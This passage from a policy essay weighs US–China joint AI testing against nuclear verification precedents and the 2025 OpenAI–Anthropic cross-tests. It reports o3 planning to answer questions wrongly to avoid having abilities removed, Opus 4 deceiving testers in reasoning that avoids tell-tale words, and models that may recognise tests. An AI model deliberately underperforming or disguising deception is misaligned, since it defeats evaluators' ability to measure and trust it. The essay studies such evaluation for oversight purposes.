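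Negotiators could write such detailed rules partly because crews from both countries had already drilled the holes, run the cables and compared the records. Each government now knew what the other's instruments could measure, although the experiment had not made either trust the other.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The experiment met all four conditions that made the allied AI tests possible. Each government owned its bombs and its test site, so it could grant access without asking a company. Each disclosed the site's geology and the bomb's position but kept the bomb's design secret. Visitors could believe the results because the measurements came from their own instruments. Both countries had weapons laboratories whose staff had measured explosions for decades and worked directly for the state.

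The most useful precedent is that the two sides tried out the instruments before a treaty in force depended on them. Neither expected to catch the other breaking the limit that day. Similarly, the teams in the allied institutes' pilot found the fault in Singapore's scoring when nothing depended on the score. American and Chinese testers would benefit from finding their own faults at a similar stage.

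The precedent also shows that rivals do not need to agree on one best method. Washington had argued for cables and Moscow preferred seismology, and the protocol allowed both. Two AI institutes that distrusted each other's tests could likewise run both sets on the same model, as long as they agreed beforehand what to do if the results conflicted.

### Where it fails

An explosion's yield is a single physical quantity with an agreed unit. If two honest teams measure different yields for the same explosion, at least one has made an error, and better instruments should bring their results closer. A model's ability has no single true value. The three scores on the allied pilot's reading test differed because the teams had written different prompts, not because any team had made an error.

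A bomb also explodes only once, while the instruments are recording it, so nobody can alter it or swap it for another after the measurement. A country could try to cheat, for example by exploding the bomb in a cavity to muffle the seismic signal, but a yield near 150 kilotons would have required an impractically large cavity. A developer, however, can copy an AI model, change it after the test or train it for the test, and technical proofs of the model's identity solve only part of that problem.

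The seismic network also made it very hard to hide a test above the treaty's limit, because a large explosion shakes instruments in many countries whether or not the testing state has announced it. An AI model that a company uses only on its own servers produces no comparable signal.

AI tests also go out of date, and a set of hacking tasks may be too easy within a year. The cable method would have worked as well on a bomb built in 1998 as on one built in 1988, because the physics of the shock wave does not change. American and Soviet negotiators needed to agree on their instruments only once, but AI negotiators would have to keep agreeing on new tests, and each new test could reopen the argument about what to disclose.

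### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models.

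All the models tested were already public, and OpenAI used Claude through a public interface (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The testers therefore had somewhat more access than an ordinary customer, but much less than CAISI now gets from the same companies.

OpenAI also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. The table gives some of its results.

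| What OpenAI tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | A password in the model's hidden instructions, and users who try to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | Both companies' reasoning models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Stating facts | Questions to answer from memory, without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
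| Scheming | 13 simulated jobs that tempt the model to break rules or lie, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least |

Anthropic's tests covered flattery, sabotage, self-preservation and help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious but also flattered users and at times confirmed their delusions, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

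The jailbreak test shows how easily a rival could have produced an unfair result without lying. OpenAI's automatic grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the responses, they found that the grader often marked a safe answer as harmful if the model had redirected the user instead of refusing. The Claude models redirected users more often, so the errors lowered their scores more. OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap came from the grader.

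The scoring rule probably made this worse, because it counted only the most harmful tenth of the responses. Suppose a model gave 1,200 safe answers and the grader wrongly marked 36 of them as completely harmful. The ordinary average would be 97%. But all 36 errors would be among the worst 120 responses, so the model would score only 70% under this rule. OpenAI looked for the errors and published what it found. A government that wanted its rival's model to fail could have published the first score without looking for errors.

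A tester could also make either company's model look safer by using more of one kind of attack. The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. o3 resisted those better but was more vulnerable when attackers hid a request in encoded text.

Some of OpenAI's other tests may have favoured Claude. OpenAI's testers had found many of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, then replayed them on Claude, which might have had different weaknesses that nobody looked for. Differences in design also made the models harder to compare. OpenAI's models accept separate instructions from the developer, but Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left these instructions out of the comparison. In a test that asked models to act as maths tutors and not reveal answers, adding developer instructions raised GPT-4.1's score to more than 75% and o3's to more than 98%.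 American and Chinese testers would have to decide whether to compare models using only the features they share or everything their developers provide.

One result bears on the worry that a capability limit would give models a reason to score low. A scheming test led o3 to believe that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored above 50%. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to answer some questions wrongly to avoid exceeding 50%. OpenAI stresses that such reasoning is highly atypical and that the test was designed to provoke it. When Opus 4 deceived the testers, its written reasoning was often harder to interpret because it seemed to avoid words associated with lying. An inspector searching transcripts for an admission would have caught o3 more easily than Opus 4.

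### Why the companies could do it

The exercise met the access condition easily because both companies already sold access to the models. But Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly, so there is a real risk that a developer will close a tester's account.

Disclosure also carried little risk. OpenAI published whole prompts, answers and passages of the models' reasoning, which the allied institutes mostly did not. But these examples concerned passwords, maths homework and similar matters, and OpenAI did not try to model real threats in full. It had also launched GPT-5 in early August, before the findings came out, so it could present several of the weaknesses as ones it had already reduced.

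Neither company had to prove much. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions and said it was not aiming for exact comparisons. As in the allied tests, nothing important depended on a score, so a company had little to gain by supplying a different model. Each company was also highly capable of testing the other's models, since its staff build and test such models every day. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard testing software, and named CAISI and the British institute as bodies that could help provide it.

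### The agreement that fell through

The companies came close to a second exercise in 2026. The Information first reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's models for flaws and dangers and promised not to keep the other's data. Each would have had access to models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones.

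The talks reached the contract stage, but the companies then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests two explanations, though neither company has confirmed them. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to guard against this, but the company being tested could not easily check that the other had honored it.

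The other explanation is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed similar cross-testing, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because a company that agrees to it creates a record that its competitors avoid creating. The argument is plausible but incomplete, since the same two companies exchanged and published criticisms of each other's models in 2025.

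Competition law is another possible obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The suit probably didn't end the testing talks, which took place earlier in the year, and it concerns the pace of development, not testing. But it may make company lawyers more cautious about any cooperation between competitors.

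The companies are still discussing ways to work together. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* describes talks among the three about an industry body. Such a body could test all of their models without any company showing its unreleased model to a direct competitor.

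### One legal system

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies. Either could have sued the other for breaking a binding promise to delete its data, and a court could have ordered the defendant to hand over internal records. This gave each company some protection even if it did not trust the other. No court has that kind of power over both the United States and China. A Chinese institute could promise to delete an American model's answers, but the developer would have no realistic way to enforce the promise.

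The shared legal system also had drawbacks, since liability and competition law may have made the companies' lawyers more cautious. Governments would avoid some of these problems because they can protect official cooperation from competition law and keep warnings confidential. An American developer might still worry that a warning from a Chinese institute would be used in an American lawsuit, and would probably want legal protection before taking part.

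OpenAI and Anthropic planned to keep their unreleased models out of the 2026 tests, even with a contract that a court could enforce. Both companies let CAISI test such models, so they evidently do not object to all outside testing. CAISI does not sell a competing model, and it belongs to a government they have reason to cooperate with. A Chinese state institute would be harder for them to accept as a tester than either CAISI or each other.

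## Arrangements open to the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments could cooperate on testing without giving each other's institutes access to unreleased models. Writers disagree about whether the two governments should. Most discuss dialogue or cooperation on AI safety in general, but their reasons also apply to joint testing.

### The case for including China

Supporters point to dangers that both countries face. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that someone could misuse a model developed in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as shared risks. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small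 Opening for Global AI Safety* cites incidents in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot went beyond the intended limits of their training or tests.

McGuire gives the fullest reply in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, accepts that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries, but thinks the Chinese government worries much more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. Singer sees signs of change, such as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's remark that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks were similar to Anthropic's. This is good evidence about Chinese researchers but weaker evidence about their government's priorities.

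Even if both governments were equally worried, each could test its own models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. Sheehan still wants contact, because it could improve each side's tests and show each what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders would assume that the other side was neglecting safety to win the race. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Silicon Valley's leaders often cite China as the reason they must race. The shared dangers are therefore a strong reason to exchange information about testing, but a weaker one to run tests together.

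Supporters argue, second, that much of the work can be done without sharing secrets. *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), published by the American technology think tank ITIF, summarises Daniel Castro's argument that the two countries do not need shared laws to do joint research or red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, suggests that the Network's narrow technical mandate could let it include Chinese experts in its discussions.

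Sheehan concedes that working out how to test for an ability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. Sheehan's example of something worth sharing even with an adversary is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely in advance, so officials would have to rely on judgement. They could easily agree that a school maths test is harmless, but they would find it much harder to agree about a test of whether a model can design a pathogen, which is the kind of test an agreement might need.

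Supporters also argue that contact now would make later agreements easier. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". Zhou Bo, also of Tsinghua, told China Daily that dialogue is more important because uncertainty about AI's possible harms can heighten fears.

McGuire agrees that a dialogue could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations, but doubts that it would change Beijing's views. In McGuire's account, American and Soviet nuclear talks produced no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The two countries then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. But their negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they had already done much of the preparation when the crisis gave the leaders a reason to settle. American and Chinese officials would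 likewise find it easier to agree on tests after a serious AI incident if their experts had already compared some.

Li and Li (2024), in *Can't leave China out of AI*, argue that China's role in advancing AI entitles it to help establish global norms. MacCarthy and Schonander call China's exclusion from the Network unfortunate. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the founders of the Chinese association CnAISDA were positioning it to participate alongside the institutes that had left China out. Participation would give China a say in shared methods, but it would not give Chinese testers access to anyone's models.

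### The case against

Opponents fear that China would use joint work to obtain technology. McGuire says Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to get what it needs to catch up. Force Distance Times (2024) argues more broadly that China "weaponizes international cooperation on public goods" and counts AI safety among the fields where the United States and its allies keep hoping for cooperation.

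The risk of leaks depends on what the two sides share, and running a public benchmark on public weights reveals very little. Bucknall and colleagues warn that one side could also hide a backdoor in jointly developed verification tools and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Washington would also receive information. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, asked whether Washington wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

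Another objection is that joint tests would make people feel safer than they should. The China Media Project wants people to judge Beijing's promises on AI safety against its unresolved safety failures. McGuire goes further and says any agreement would be impossible to verify.

Suppose a test passes 95% of safe models but also 60% of dangerous ones, because some dangerous models hide their abilities. A government that put the chance of danger at 25% before the test should lower it only to about 17% after a pass. If it took the pass as proof of safety and relaxed its own precautions, it could end up less safe than it would have been without the test.

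Sheehan argues that talks can give each side confidence that the other understands a risk, even if neither trusts the other's intentions. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a danger, American experts could ask detailed questions and often tell whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about it. An article in China-US Focus likewise calls "strategic mutual trust" unrealistic and recommends limited technical cooperation. This answers the objection to exchanging methods. It is much less helpful for a test meant to show that a model is safe, because the other side may understand a danger and still hide it.

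McGuire's claim that verification is impossible seems too sweeping. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made serious efforts. But such rules may concern computing power, which is easier to check than safety.

China's presence could also make allies less open with one another. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government, and the Atlantic Council thinks some members may not accept China in policy work. Neither explicitly cites loss of candour, but it would be a sensible reason for such reluctance. The pilot's teams showed one another their code and published a mistaken score. If Chinese officials were present, members might keep quiet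 about weaknesses in American models or move the useful discussions to a smaller group.

That is a good argument against full membership, but not against a separate exercise between the two countries. IAPS also describes membership tiers that include observers. As an observer, China could discuss published methods without joining the calls where members compare their logs.

The last objection is that China would use the talks to stall or extract concessions. McGuire says the Chinese delegation in 2024 complained about chip controls, and that Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese actors have pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that international trade rules then helped them justify imposing those standards on foreign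 companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues consider this case an exception in standard-setting.

Singer and Sheehan both support talks but would refuse to trade chips for safety promises, and Sheehan would leave the talks if China wanted only that trade. McGuire would tighten export controls during the talks and thinks this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing could then accuse Washington of stalling too. Both sides could limit this problem with a small exercise with fixed tasks and a deadline. If one team missed the deadline, the other could publish its own results and stop.

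Most of these objections become stronger as testing gets closer to secret models. The table lists five arrangements, from least to most demanding, and shows how far each of the four conditions is met in late 2026.

| Arrangement | Access | Disclosure | Belief in the result | Counterparts | What a good result would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Not needed | Met for harmless methods | Hardly needed | Available if both governments authorise them | Each side understands how the other tests |
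| Testing the same open-weight model | Met | Met for harmless tasks | Met, because each side can repeat the test | Available if both governments authorise them | Both teams measure this model in much the same way |
| Testing each other's released models by consent | Unmet for closed American models | Met for harmless tasks | Partly met | Partly met | The public version had this score on this date |
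| Testing by a third party | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet until both sides trust the host | Capable hosts exist, but none has a mandate from both governments | An outside body found the model above or below a limit |
| Testing unreleased models in a sealed facility | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | The weights supplied had this score on these tasks |

### Exchanging test methods

In the simplest arrangement, experts from each side would explain how they choose tasks, write prompts, set limits and score answers. Singer suggests starting with how to organise red teams. Each side would have something to offer because, in Sheehan's view, the United States has researched the safety of advanced models for longer, while China has several years' experience of running a compulsory system for registering and testing them.

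The existing dialogue could include joint testing without a new agreement, since the White House and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both describe the dialogue's purpose broadly. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could supply the experts. Singer also wants the US government to work closely with American developers, to draw on their expertise and avoid revealing secrets by accident.

Singer proposes that neither side share its methods for getting models to disclose sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase risks. These limits are sensible, but under them the two sides would learn least about models' most dangerous abilities.

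If the exchange went well, American and Chinese officials could each say that the other side's testers knew how to look for a particular danger, but not whether the other side had used those methods on its best model or what it had found.

### Testing the same open-weight model

Running a test together would expose differences that a description of methods might leave out. The two sides could test a model from a third country, such as one made by the French company Mistral, so that neither had a national product to defend. Each team would download the weights, and they would compare hashes to confirm that their files were identical.

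Suppose they agree on 500 tasks and run them separately. The American team's score is 70%, or 350 tasks solved, and the Chinese team's is 66%, or 330. The standard errors are

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 2.05 points and √(0.66 × 0.34 / 500) ≈ 2.12 points.

If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.12²), or about 2.95 points, so the four-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good teams would get a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the instruments are consistent.

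The instruments could still differ despite this result. The 95% range for the true difference runs from about 2 points in the Chinese team's favour to nearly 10 in the American team's. If the teams had found the same gap using 2,000 tasks, it would have been 2.7 standard errors, which would have given them good reason to look for a cause.

The two teams could learn more from the original 500 tasks by comparing results task by task. Suppose 30 tasks were solved only in the American run and 10 only in the Chinese run, while the other 460 had the same outcome in both. If the methods were equivalent, each of those 40 tasks would have been equally likely to be solved in either run. A split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the teams should look for a small fault. But if 110 tasks were solved only in the American run and 90 only in the Chinese run, chance could easily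 explain the split. The total scores are the same in both cases, so the teams should agree in advance to exchange results for every task.

This arrangement meets all four conditions once both governments authorise the teams. But even if the scores matched exactly, neither team would learn anything about the other country's unreleased models.

A later exercise could study a problem that both countries already have. Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that the two countries have a converging interest in the oversight of advanced open-weight models. The teams could measure how much extra training it takes to remove such a model's refusals, and whether a proposed defence makes this harder. They would need to agree in advance how much to publish, because a good method for testing a defence may also help people defeat it. MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington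 not to use such work to press China into giving up open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies.

### Testing each other's released models by consent

The next arrangement would cover closed models already on sale. China has more to gain at first, because American companies do not offer their best models in China, while CAISI can download most of China's.

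Each developer would have to agree, and the US government might have to as well, since it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026. As a first step, each government could name one institute, which would get an account for a month to run a fixed set of harmless tasks. Ten attempts at each of 500 tasks would give the testers 5,000 answers, probably too few to help much in training a competing model. Capping the length of each answer would reduce that risk further.

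Because the models would be public, outsiders such as a university in another country could buy access and repeat the tasks to check the results. If their scores were very different, the two institutes would have to explain why. The developer could still recognise the institute's account and send its questions to another model, but proofs like those FlashProve produces could eventually make such a swap much harder.

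A good result would show how the public version of a model, with its usual safeguards, performed on the tasks tested. It would not show how the model performs without those safeguards, or whether the developer has a stronger model.

MacCarthy and Schonander advise leaving such access out of the talks, which is probably wise for the newest models, especially those with strong hacking skills. Starting with an older closed model would be less controversial, and the two sides could still practise handling accounts, logs and disputed scores.

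### A third party as host

If neither the United States nor China would let the other test its models, both might let a third party host the tests. Each developer would give the host access to its model, and each government would supply some of the tasks. The host would run all the tasks on both models and report only what the governments had agreed to share, such as whether each model stayed below a limit. Neither country would see the other's tasks or transcripts.

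The host would then hold secrets from both countries, and both would have to believe that the host could protect them. Each government could also check the host's work, for example by testing an open-weight model itself and then giving it to the host under a code name. If their scores were far apart, the government and the host could look for the cause before anything important depended on the host's results.

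Singapore has led or helped lead each of the Network's joint exercises. It tests in both English and Mandarin and has its own testing software. Its published exercises have dealt mainly with general knowledge, harmful requests, fraud and data leaks, so it would probably need help with tests for weapons or advanced hacking.

The United Kingdom has more experience testing the dangerous subjects. It has its own private tests for hacking and has examined unreleased American models. But it is a close American ally, and its institute tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. Beijing would probably want a co-host it considers more neutral.

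No international body has a staff that regularly tests advanced models, although such a body might seem fairer. Bucknall and colleagues describe one precedent for shared scientific work, a 2024 report on the safety of advanced AI that involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. Its contributors reviewed existing research, so no government had to give them a model. The two governments also disagree about global governance, which would make it hard for them to settle on a permanent body.

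Unlike these other hosts, the European Union can test some models without the developer's consent. The Next Web reported in August, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any company that puts such models on the EU market, wherever it is based, so the Commission could test American and Chinese models under the same rules.

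This would help most with released models. A developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model off the EU market, though it would lose EU customers. It is less clear whether the Commission can examine models that a company is still testing. According to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

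The Commission's job is to enforce European law, not an agreement between the United States and China, and it has no duty to give either government its detailed findings. It may also struggle to look neutral. Reuters reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. If it ignored similar incidents at Chinese companies, Washington would have grounds to call it biased. Still, an evaluation of both countries' models using the same published method would give each government evidence that neither had produced.

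A good result from any of these hosts would support the claim that an outside body had tested a model and found it below an agreed limit. The claim would be only as reliable as the host's methods and independence. It would cover unreleased models only if their developers, or the governments with authority over those developers, agreed to supply the models.

### A sealed facility for unreleased models

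The most demanding arrangement would let one side test the other's unreleased model without handing the model to the testers or revealing the test tasks to the developer. Lawfare describes a cryptographic version in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only a result that it can verify.

In a physical version, the two governments could set up a room in a third country, with computers that had no outside connection. Both would inspect the testing code. They could buy the computers in identical pairs. One side would choose which machine in each pair to use, and the other would take its twin apart to look for hidden parts. The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests used a similar rule for measuring equipment. The developer would bring the weights and record their hash, the testers would bring encrypted tasks, and the machines would run the test. Only the agreed result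 would leave the room. Both sides would then watch every storage device being destroyed.

The form of the result would limit how much information it could leak. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries at most about nine bits (log₂ 501). A list of solved tasks could carry up to 500 bits, and full transcripts could carry millions. Nine bits are too few to transmit a model's weights, or even one long task. But a single score would make it much harder to find a fault like the one in the pilot. The teams would need to practise on an open-weight model first, with full logs, and then use exactly the same set-up for the secret model.

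None of the four conditions is met in late 2026. No developer is known to have offered an unreleased model for such a test, and neither government has agreed to bring its sensitive tasks. No institute in either country is known to have the authority to make developers take part. Even good seals would not stop a developer from training the model to underperform beforehand, or stop the model from recognising that it was being tested.

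Some of the groundwork has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo) reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. This may make some companies more willing to help design a facility, but supporting such tools is a much smaller step than handing over an unreleased model. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers from China and Western countries, discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It notes that the methods "vary in maturity" and need more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

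The sealed facility would avoid one problem of ordinary inspections, because the developer would bring the model to the testers and they would not have to enter its data centre. According to War on the Rocks, verification is hardest when inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. In a data centre, the same chips can likewise serve customers, train a new model and store trade secrets.

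For the same reason, the testers could not find out whether the developer had a stronger model that it had not submitted. They could say only that the weights with a particular hash had scored below an agreed limit on particular tasks.
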